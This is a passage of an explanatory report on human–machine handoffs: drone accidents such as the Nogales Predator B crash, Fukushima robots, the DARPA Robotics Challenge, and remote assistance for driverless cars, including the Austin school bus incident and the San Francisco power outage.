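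The pilot's limited experience and training on the Predator B made the mistake more likely. The pilot had flown the older Predator A for 519 hours, but its console had no condition lever. The pilot had 27 hours on the Predator B, five of them in training. According to the NTSB, the training had left out five modules, including handovers on the ground and in the air. The Air Force official who reviewed the training refused to approve the pilot, but not until 5 May, ten days after the crash. CBP had relied on a verbal approval from an employee who was still learning to do that official's job.

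The console failures had also become routine, with 16 logged since December 2005, including two just before the accident flight. Staff usually restarted the equipment without finding the cause. Swapping the processor cards before take-off could have moved a fault to the backup console. Investigators could not reproduce the failures in tests after the crash.

An almost identical handoff had gone wrong 21 months earlier. In July 2004, the US Coast Guard was testing the Altair, a close relative of the Predator B, when the left-hand console malfunctioned. The crew moved control to the right-hand console, where a fuel switch was apparently in the wrong position, and the engine stopped. The pilot followed a checklist and restarted it. Williams (2004), in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, notes that the aircraft was high enough for a restart.

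Williams, a researcher at the FAA, published that account 16 months before the Nogales crash, but it did not lead to a change that prevented a repeat. In *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, a report dated the same month as the crash, Williams (2006) proposed linking the two stations during a handoff so that every setting on the receiving station matches the one on the sending station.

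One proposal after the crash was to block a transfer between the consoles whenever their levers were set differently. The NTSB could not judge whether this would work, because CBP and General Atomics had not yet released the details. In principle, a block is better than a checklist because it still works when the pilot is in a hurry. But it would have to compare the new console's levers with the drone's actual settings, since the old console may be frozen. It would also need to show the pilot which lever was wrong. A block with no override could leave a drone with no working controls if a lever or its sensor broke.

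The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) lists the Board's 22 recommendations, 17 to CBP and five to the FAA. They included keeping the transponder powered after an engine failure, finding a way to restart the engine without a direct radio link, training pilots in emergency procedures, and having a backup pilot readily available. The Board also wanted the FAA to extend the established emergency procedures for piloted aircraft to drones.

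Blocking mismatched transfers would not prevent every accidental shutdown. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a 2012 crash in the Seychelles describes an MQ-9, the military version of the Predator B, whose pilot had left the flaps extended after take-off. A warning appeared that the pilot could have cleared by moving the flap lever. Eight seconds later, the pilot instead moved the condition lever to "stop".

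The sensor operator noticed the engine failure within another eight seconds, and a second pilot came forward to help. But the flight data show no attempt to restart the engine. The crew tried to land without completing the steps to lower the wheels, and the drone skidded along the runway, rose again and fell into the sea. No handoff was involved, so the accident is evidence only about the lever and the crew's response. A safeguard that required confirmation before stopping an engine in flight might have helped in both accidents.

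### How often do handoffs cause accidents?

Williams collected accident records from the US Army, Navy and Air Force and sorted them by cause. An accident could have more than one cause. The human-factors category covered errors by the crew and problems with displays, alarms and procedures.

| Drone | Accidents | Share involving human factors | Most common human-factors issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter (Army) | 32 | 47% | Landing errors |
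| Shadow (Army) | 24 | 21% | No single leading issue |
| Pioneer (Navy) | 239 | 28% | Landing errors |
| Predator (Air Force) | 12 | 67% | Procedural errors |

Mechanical and electrical failures were more common than human-factors problems for every drone in the table except the Predator. The differences between drones partly reflect how people flew them. A pilot standing beside the runway landed the Hunter and the Pioneer with a handheld controller. When the aircraft flew towards the pilot, left and right were reversed. The Shadow's automatic landing system removed that source of error but failed in a quarter of the Shadow's accidents.

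Handoff accidents were rare in these records, but they affected several types of drone. One Predator crew did the steps of a transfer between control stations in the wrong order and turned off the engine and the system that kept the aircraft stable, so it dived and crashed. In a Hunter accident, a maintenance worker had switched off the autopilot and forgotten to switch it back on. The pilot beside the runway didn't use the autopilot, so he or she didn't notice that it was off. The pilot who took over inside the control station expected the autopilot to hold the drone's height and did not notice the descent in time.

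Williams found problems with transfers in almost every drone system, and a common theme was that the crew receiving control did not know the system's settings. This pattern supports matching the settings automatically and displaying any that differ. To tell whether transfers are the most dangerous part of a flight, researchers would also need to know how many went well. On the Nogales flight alone, pilots relieved one another at least three times without trouble before the consoles were switched.

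The percentages in the table are not directly comparable either. The Air Force data covered only the most serious class of accident, while the Navy list included less serious ones. Many of the records were short summaries or a single sentence, and Williams sometimes had to classify them by personal judgement. There were only 12 Predator accidents, so reclassifying one would change the human-factors share by about eight percentage points.

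Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008), in *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, used a larger set of 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents from fiscal years 1997 to 2005, 48 of which were related to the crew. They sorted those 48 with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which records both an operator's immediate error and the conditions behind it, such as poor equipment or supervision. They then looked for combinations that tended to occur together.

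They found four recurring patterns. Two of these, covering about 27 mishaps (57% of the crew-related mishaps and 29% of the whole set), were consistent with people failing to perceive something important in their surroundings. Most of the mishaps could be traced to organisational problems and the technology the crews were using. The analysis was exploratory and 48 cases is a small number for finding such patterns, so the exact percentages matter less than the finding that crew errors often had causes outside the crew.

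How investigators assign causes also affects the results. Williams reports that an earlier analysis by Tvaryanas found the interface discussed in 89% of Predator accidents, but cited as a cause in only 44% of those. Nogales would probably produce the same discrepancy, because someone coding only the probable cause would record the skipped checklist and missing instructor but omit the lever, display and alarm described in the full letter.

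Another Army analysis, by Manning and colleagues, attributed 18 of 56 drone accidents to human error and classed 61% of those 18 as "unsafe acts". Williams objected that these categories did not identify specific design faults. "Unsafe act" could describe both forgetting to match a lever and steering the wrong way on landing, but these errors need different remedies.

More recent data have the same limitation. In research published in 2025, Richardson examined a database of drone accidents from 2008 to 2019. Technical failures were still the largest cause, and most of the accidents caused by human factors were again coded as unsafe acts. Richardson expects human factors to account for a growing share as the technology becomes more reliable. That seems plausible, but a larger share would not necessarily mean more human errors. If technical failures fell from 70 to 30 a year while human-factors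 accidents stayed at 30, their share would rise from 30% to 50%.

None of these analyses has a separate category for handoffs, so they can't supply a failure rate. To measure one, operators would have to record every transfer, including those that went well and those that someone corrected before they caused any damage.

### Ground robots at Fukushima

A ground robot can usually stop when something goes wrong, but stopping isn't enough if nobody can reach it. After the nuclear accident at Fukushima in March 2011, radiation kept people out of parts of the reactor buildings. Operators mostly sent in robots under direct remote control, although robots that could drive themselves indoors already existed, including the one at the Idaho National Laboratory.

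Teleoperation was a reasonable choice. The buildings contained rubble, stairs and wet floors where no developer had been able to test software. A robot that got stuck could block the route for the next one, and nobody could safely go in to free it. The untrained operators would also have struggled to judge when to trust the software. With a camera picture and a joystick, they could at least see a hazard and stop.

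But direct control made the robots depend on their data links. Thick concrete walls weakened radio signals, so the Japanese robot Quince trailed a communication cable. In October 2011, the cable failed while Quince was returning from a survey of the upper floors of the Unit 2 reactor building. Its operators lost control, and the robot stayed on the third floor.

Quince's loss shows the value of limited autonomy, such as retracing a known route to a place where the operator can reconnect. It doesn't show that the operators should have let robots explore by themselves. Retracing its route would still have been difficult for Quince on stairs with a damaged cable lying behind it. A second robot carrying a radio relay might have been more practical.

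### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

Fukushima inspired the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition in which robots performed tasks that might be needed after a disaster. In the final in June 2015, 23 teams had an hour per run for tasks such as driving a car, getting out of it, opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs. The organisers restricted communication during the indoor tasks, so operators received detailed data only in short bursts, up to 30 seconds apart. A team that had to intervene physically, for example to pick up a fallen robot, received a ten-minute penalty.

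Adam Norton and colleagues studied how people and robots worked together in the final by observing the operators of 20 teams in their control rooms and all 23 robots on the course. They compared each team's methods with its attempts at each task, its times and its critical incidents. Teams tended to do better when they balanced the work between operator and robot and combined data from several sensors in views that the operator could change. The teams had very different robots, budgets and experience, so the comparison can't prove that the interface caused the better results.

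Christopher Atkeson and colleagues, who competed as a joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University, concluded that better human-robot interaction would be among the most cost-effective ways to improve performance. Operator errors were an important cause of failure, and the robots often carried out mistaken commands without checking them. The team argued that robots should detect operators' errors as well as their own.

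Their robot was the only one in the final to attempt every task over two runs without falling or needing physical help. Its software checked for signs that the robot was about to fall and could freeze it in a stable position while the operators worked out what was wrong. This is a good fallback for a handoff because the robot becomes safe before the operators have to understand the problem, but it works better when the robot is standing on both feet than when it is halfway through a step.

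The competition was still easier than Fukushima in that teams knew most of the tasks in advance and had practised them for months.

### What the failures have in common

The most obvious shared problem is mismatched settings. At Nogales and on the Altair, the receiving console sent the engine a command that nobody intended. In another Hunter accident, one runway pilot handed over to another during training, and the second did not check a switch on the control box. Checklists can prevent these mistakes, but in each case a computer could have compared the settings more reliably than a busy person.

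A wrong setting can also be in software, where no lever shows it. After one Shadow drone was damaged on landing, its crew sent a command to stop the engine, but the drone's antenna was broken, so the command never arrived and stayed pending in the control station. When the same crew took control of a second Shadow that was coming in to land, the station sent it the old command, and it crashed. The crew had skipped checklist steps, but the display also gave no clear sign that a command was pending.

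This is one example of hidden machine state, in which a system is doing or about to do something that its operator can't easily see. Another is an accident involving a Global Hawk, a large and highly automated drone. After it landed at an alternate airport, its crew commanded it to taxi. The planning software had treated a difference in height between two points on the ground as a descent in flight, and so had set the taxi speed to 155 knots. The crew didn't know this, and the drone ran off the runway.

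Sometimes the machine's information is wrong. In November 2000, damaged antennas made a Navy Fire Scout helicopter measure its height as 2 feet when it was hovering at 500 feet. After its crew gave the command to land, it descended 2 feet, registered a landing and shut down its engine. The crew might have caught the error before handing over the landing if they had seen the software's height reading beside an independent one.

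Pilots also take over more slowly when the interface hides what the automation is doing. Williams describes an early Predator interface whose main display did not show whether the autopilot was on. While it was on, the pilot's flight controls had no effect. Turning it off meant going through four menus, which took about seven seconds on average. At its cruising speed of 70 knots, the Predator travelled about 250 metres before the pilot could make the first correction.

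Unclear authority is harder to find in the records, because investigators don't always ask who thought they were in charge. Williams identified one Hunter and two Shadow accidents in which other people overrode the pilot controlling the aircraft. At Nogales, the pilot was formally in command, but the technician recalled recommending the switch, telling the pilot the drone needed to start its lost-link routine, and cutting the link. The instructor, who might have taken charge, was in another building.

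Responsibility was also unclear between the crew and air traffic control. Controllers considered the loss of contact an emergency, but neither they nor the pilot declared one. The drone's permit required the pilot to tell controllers which lost-link route it would follow, but the pilot did not, and CBP had changed some routes without informing them. Controllers expected the drone to stay at 15,000 feet and follow the course it had flown after earlier lost links, but it was gliding towards the ground. They did clear the airspace below it, which reduced the danger to other aircraft.

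The crews' fallbacks were also often poorly prepared. Helios, an experimental high-altitude aircraft, broke up in turbulence in 2003. Its pilot was already busy preparing a handoff, which investigators considered a contributing factor. Taking over would not have been enough, because the control panel offered only autopilot settings. The pilot had no direct way to steady the aircraft or to recognise that it was about to go out of control.

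At Nogales, the lost-link routine would have taken the drone out of its reserved airspace even with a working engine. Another pilot had set the routine's initial altitude to 9,000 feet while preparing the mission, and nobody had raised it for the area where the drone was now flying. A drone already above the set altitude skipped the routine's climb and headed for a point at that altitude, 2.5 nautical miles away. From 15,000 feet, it would therefore have descended below the reserved airspace, which began at 14,000 feet, and might have lost its radio link for longer.

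The routine also had no safe ending, because if nobody could restore the link, the drone would circle until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along the route. CBP and the contractor that planned the route had checked that it avoided populated areas only by looking at satellite pictures on a website, some of them up to three years old. The NTSB recommended giving the drone a safe place to crash. That would help after a simple radio failure, but a drone whose engine had stopped might not reach it, so the operator would need to choose crash sites along the whole route.

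## What happens when a driverless car asks a remote person for help?

A driverless taxi that asks for help normally keeps driving itself. It sends a question to a remote person, waits for the answer and then decides what to do. Engineers call this remote assistance. The remote person doesn't have to match levers or take over a moving vehicle, as the pilot at Nogales had to, because the car hands over one decision, not the steering. This avoids most of the problems of driving over a data link, but a wrong answer can still send the car past a stopped school bus, and a late answer can leave it stuck in a junction.

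### From question to answer

Much of what outsiders know about these exchanges comes from letters that seven US companies sent to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the staff who help Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. Waymo's agents answer a request and return to a pool rather than watching any particular car, and their next request may come from a different car in a different city.

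Suppose a robotaxi finds a lorry unloading in its lane, with cones around it. The exchange runs roughly as follows:

1. The car slows or stops, and sends a request along with a view of the scene.
2. The company's software assigns the request to a free agent. At Waymo, the agent must be certified for that kind of request.
3. The agent answers a question, approves the car's plan or suggests another path.
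4. The car compares the advice with what its sensors detect at that moment, and follows, delays or rejects it.

The process varies by company. Zoox staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and see the car's planned actions. Motional's cars usually request help when they are stationary or moving very slowly, and they propose a plan. The agent might approve it or suggest an alternative, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. If remote advice can't solve the problem, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone out to it.

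Waymo's cars keep working on the problem while they wait for a remote agent. Waymo told Markey in a letter that the cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. The cars also ask in some cases where they could confidently proceed, as an extra check. When an agent answers, the average exchange takes "a matter of seconds".

People take about seven seconds to understand unfamiliar traffic on a screen, so an agent may need that long too, although a narrow question should take less time. Waymo measures how quickly its agents handle requests as well as whether they are right, and measuring speed could tempt some to answer before they have looked properly.

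Remote staff play no part in avoiding collisions, which happen too fast for them to intervene. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, the car braked by itself from 17 mph. According to the NTSB, an agent in Michigan then called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The student reported minor injuries.

### When the remote person drives

Tesla lets its remote staff do more. According to Tesla's letter to Markey, they can change the car's path, move it a short distance forwards or backwards, unlock its doors and restart its systems. If nothing else works, they can drive it. They may take over only at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla says they can take direct control only when the car is stopped, which would be safer.

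Tesla presents this as a rare last resort for moving a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or its own field staff. That is sensible, because a car that can only stop and ask may block a road for a long time. But it brings back the problems of steering with a delay. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, which could matter next to a kerb or a pedestrian. Tesla did not tell Markey how long its delay is.

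Markey also asked each company about any crash or near miss that remote help had contributed to. Motional reported none, Tesla did not answer the question in its letter, and Waymo withheld its answer as confidential. Companies report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Waymo and Zoox let NHTSA publish their written account of each crash, but Waymo notes that some companies do not. Without that account, a reader may be unable to tell whether the software or a remote person was driving.

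The line between advising a car and driving it is not always clear. Waymo states that it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool for moving a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. A remote agent could prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the traffic lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. Telling a car to move at a set speed and angle is close to driving it, even if the car's software carries out the command.

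### The school bus in Austin

The best-documented failure of remote assistance happened in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account based partly on video.

A school bus travelling west had stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The street has two lanes in each direction and a turning lane, with no barrier down the middle, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

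An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car overtook the Waymo car on the right and passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hit.

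The car was therefore right to stop and would have broken no law by staying there, but asking for help made the result worse.

The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account does not explain why the agent answered "No". Markey's office raised two possibilities, but neither looks like a good explanation. One is that the agent had no US driving licence, but the agent was in Michigan, and the Waymo staff who don't need a US licence work in the Philippines. The other is that a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture, but Waymo's typical delay to its US centres is 150 milliseconds, and the bus's stop arms were out for much longer than that. A frozen or blurred picture could still have misled the agent.

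The question may have contributed to the agent's error because it asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could have meant that it wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. The agent might also have glanced at the flashing lights during a moment when they were dark. Four cars had already driven past the bus, which could have suggested to a hurried agent that its signals were off. These are guesses, but investigators could check them against the recorded video and the agent's screen.

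### Why the car accepted a wrong answer

All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". Waymo wrote more cautiously that its system can reject suggestions and is designed to refuse unsafe paths. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from Markey's office, argues that the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances.

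The car can catch some kinds of bad advice more easily than others. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist is about to ride into it, the car's own sensors can detect the cyclist. Waymo has published a video of a car holding back in this situation. In Austin, the agent supplied a fact rather than a path. The lane ahead was clear, so a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong. The danger depended on what the school bus's stop arms meant, which was what the car had asked the agent about.

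A car that trusts its agents will also tend to accept their rare mistakes. Suppose its software puts the probability that the signals are active at 60%, and treats agents as right 99% of the time. After the agent answers "No", the probability falls to:

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.01}{0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.4 \times 0.99} \approx 1.5\%$$

The car would then drive on. If its software had started at 99%, the same answer would have lowered the probability to 50%, which should be enough to keep the car waiting. Nobody outside Waymo knows whether its software combines evidence this way, or what probability it started with. But the general problem is hard to avoid, because a car usually asks for help when its own evidence is weak, so it has little evidence to outweigh the answer.

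Passing a school bus that is loading children could kill a child, while waiting behind one whose signals are off delays the car by a minute. Designers could therefore require two remote agents to agree before the car passes a possible school bus, or require the car to wait until its own cameras show that the stop arms have folded away. Either rule would hold up traffic more often.

The Austin case disproves the claim that the car will always catch dangerous advice, at least for Waymo, but it doesn't show how often the car does. The other five vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street that morning were ordinary passenger cars, so human drivers did no better.

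### The federal inquiries

Two federal bodies, NHTSA and the NTSB, are investigating how Waymo's cars behave around school buses. NHTSA can require a manufacturer to fix a defect. The NTSB looks for causes and makes recommendations, which it can't enforce.

NHTSA opened its first evaluation on 17 October 2025, after a Waymo car drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta. Waymo traced the problem to its software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted on 10 December, describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a bus and then set off again too early. Waymo had updated the affected cars by 17 November. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo told the public that the updated cars performed better than human drivers in this situation. But the Austin school district reported five more incidents in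 November after the update, and asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times.

The January case came after the update too. The NTSB is also examining an incident two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports another incident, on 25 March.

In November 2026, NHTSA replaced its evaluation with a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. A recall query is an investigation of whether a recall fixed the defect. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo completed the software update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that NHTSA did not disclose the total, and that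 Waymo says it received no further citations after March.

Opening a query does not mean that NHTSA has found the update inadequate. The number of recorded incidents would probably rise after November 2025 if Waymo drove more miles or if schools began looking for them. To find the cause, NHTSA will also have to separate incidents in which the software decided by itself to set off from those in which the car moved because of a remote agent's answer. A software update might prevent the first kind of incident without preventing the second.

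The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the Austin case as ongoing. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until 2027 or 2028.

### What the companies told Markey

None of the seven companies disclosed how often its cars receive help, and several called the figure confidential or potentially misleading. Waymo argued that the number of requests is "not material" to how well its system performs, because cars ask for help when they don't need it and often resolve the matter themselves. That is a fair objection to judging a car by how many requests it makes, but it doesn't justify withholding the number of times an agent's answer changed what a car did, which Markey also asked for.

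Markey's original letter to the companies cites a 2021 Reuters report in which an anonymous former Waymo operator described stepping in about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements (times when a person or the system switched off the self-driving) in more than 600,000 miles in 2020. These figures may measure different things, and both are too old to describe today's cars.

The companies were somewhat more open about delay. These figures, collected by Markey's office, are for one direction only.

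| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | Not given |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Markey's office regards the spread as a sign that each company sets its own safety threshold. It cites Neumeier and colleagues' 2019 experiment on remote driving, but acknowledges that nobody has established how long a delay is dangerous in remote assistance. The table probably measures the wrong thing for cases where the remote person answers a question. Using staff abroad adds about 200 milliseconds to a Waymo exchange that already takes seconds. The total wait matters much more, especially the longest waits, and Waymo gave only a vague average.

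The delay to Tesla's staff matters more than any figure in the table, because they are the only ones who may steer.

Licensing caused more political concern. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold a Philippine driving licence, although Waymo trains them in local US road rules. The other companies require their agents to hold a US licence, except for a few Motional staff who can't get one because of a disability. Carter (2026), a member of the House of Representatives, asked the Department of Transportation to investigate the use of foreign staff.

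A US licence is some evidence that an agent knows what a school bus's stop arm means. But an agent in Michigan made the only error described in detail, so moving every job to the United States would not have prevented it. Showing agents in both countries the same recorded scenes and comparing their mistakes would be a better test. Waymo already trains and assesses agents with recorded events, so it may have the data.

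Working conditions also vary. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, by day or night. May Mobility's staff work less than eight hours, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Since attention declines during long periods of watching, the shorter shifts look safer, but neither company published error rates that would show whether they are.

### About 70 agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent on duty. Waymo has to employ several times more agents to keep 70 on duty day and night, though some news reports have described 70 as the total it employs.

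Nobody watches a car that hasn't asked for help, so the ratio doesn't mean that each agent supervises 43 cars. It does roughly limit how often agents can answer. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. If each answer takes 30 seconds and agents never pause, they can give about 1.4 million answers a week. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, so agents can answer at most about once every 3 miles.

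The true rate must be much lower, since agents take breaks and need spare time for busy periods. The staffing figure is compatible with one answer every 30 miles or one every 300, so it can't replace the number that Waymo withheld.

### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a junction with dark signals as one where everyone must stop and take turns. But they sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution from the company's early days. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that a "concentrated spike" in these requests created a backlog and added to congestion.

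Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to California's utilities regulator. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests for help rose far above their usual number, and agents took longer to answer. Some cars stood still at dark junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and began parking its cars or calling them back to its depots. It resumed service the next day in areas that had power.

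Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 Waymo cars driving in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually continued by itself. Waymo staff or tow trucks retrieved cars on 62 occasions, and first responders moved two cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency* (2026). KQED also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, an average of about two per car.

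Waymo points out that heavy traffic or other drivers, not dark signals, caused some of the stops. It did not report how many cars were waiting for an agent or how long they waited. Its filing therefore supports the conclusion that slow answers blocked junctions, but it does not provide enough data to estimate how much of the gridlock they caused.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so their software could usually handle them. The problem was the rule that a car had to wait for an answer once it had asked a question. Like the office assistants that waited indefinitely for their users, the cars had no good fallback when nobody replied. Stopping made each car safe by itself, but a junction is a bad place to stop, and one stationary robotaxi could trap another. According to an analysis published by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, clearing such a jam may require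 moving the cars in a particular order. A system that treats every car as independent may struggle to do that.

The surge also delayed calls to Waymo's first-responder line, which was meant to help when a car got stuck. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called the line 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. Waymo attributed the delays to the same surge in requests, according to the SFCTA, the county's transport authority.

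Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a region as having no power, so that cars there ask less often. These changes address the cause by reducing requests instead of only adding people to answer them. They also remove a human check from some crossings, which seems reasonable after 7,000 successful ones but makes the software's judgement more important. At a public hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but couldn't say how many people it had added.

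Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the 2008 study of people supervising four simulated aircraft, argued that the outage showed a need to regulate remote assistance (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Insurance Journal, 2025). A rule requiring a fallback for when a car's question goes unanswered might have helped that evening, but a limit on transmission delay would not have.

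### Is asking for help safe enough?

There is a strong case for letting the car keep control while a remote person advises it. A connection delay that would disrupt remote steering hardly affects advice, and the car can carry on or pull over if the connection fails. The person can also help judge unusual situations, where software is weakest, without having to build up the awareness needed to drive.

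Waymo's safety record gives this some support. The company told Markey that, across 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. That figure covers the whole system, including remote help, so frequent dangerous advice would probably have affected it. But it doesn't count mistakes that harmed nobody by luck, as in Austin.

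Stopping is also a weaker safeguard than the companies suggest, because a stationary car may be safe for its passengers but dangerous for other people. Stopping worked on East Oltorf Street until the agent answered, but in San Francisco stopping was the problem. KQED also reports that on 1 March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance that was heading to a mass shooting in Austin.

To judge the arrangement, outsiders would need to know how often agents answer, how often they are wrong and how often the car rejects a wrong answer. If $n$ is the number of answers per million miles, $e$ the share that are wrong and $r$ the share of wrong answers that the car rejects, the number of wrong answers it acts on is:

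$$n \times e \times (1 - r)$$

The companies have published none of the three, so the table uses invented values to show how much each one matters for a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week.

| One answer every | Share of answers that are wrong | Share of wrong answers the car rejects | Wrong answers acted on per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 4 |
| 10 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 200 |

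Many of these mistakes would be trivial, such as an unnecessary detour, so investigators would also need to know how serious they were. An independent audit in 2025 found that Waymo's remote assistance followed the industry's recommended practices. That is reassuring about training and procedures, but it doesn't show how often agents are right.

### Who sets the rules

When Markey's office published its findings in March 2026, no federal standards governed remote assistance. The office said he would introduce a bill on where remote staff work, what qualifications they need, how long the delay may be and what companies must report. The reporting requirement would probably help most, since nobody can set a sensible limit on delay or staffing without the missing figures.

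Zoox operates under a federal exemption from NHTSA that expressly allows remote guidance and imposes training and reporting requirements. NHTSA can therefore set such conditions, but these apply only to Zoox.

California has gone further by regulating the training of remote staff. A 2024 state law also gave companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line that connects first responders to a person within 30 seconds. That limit would have applied to the dispatcher who waited 53 minutes, but it does not cover a car's own request for help.
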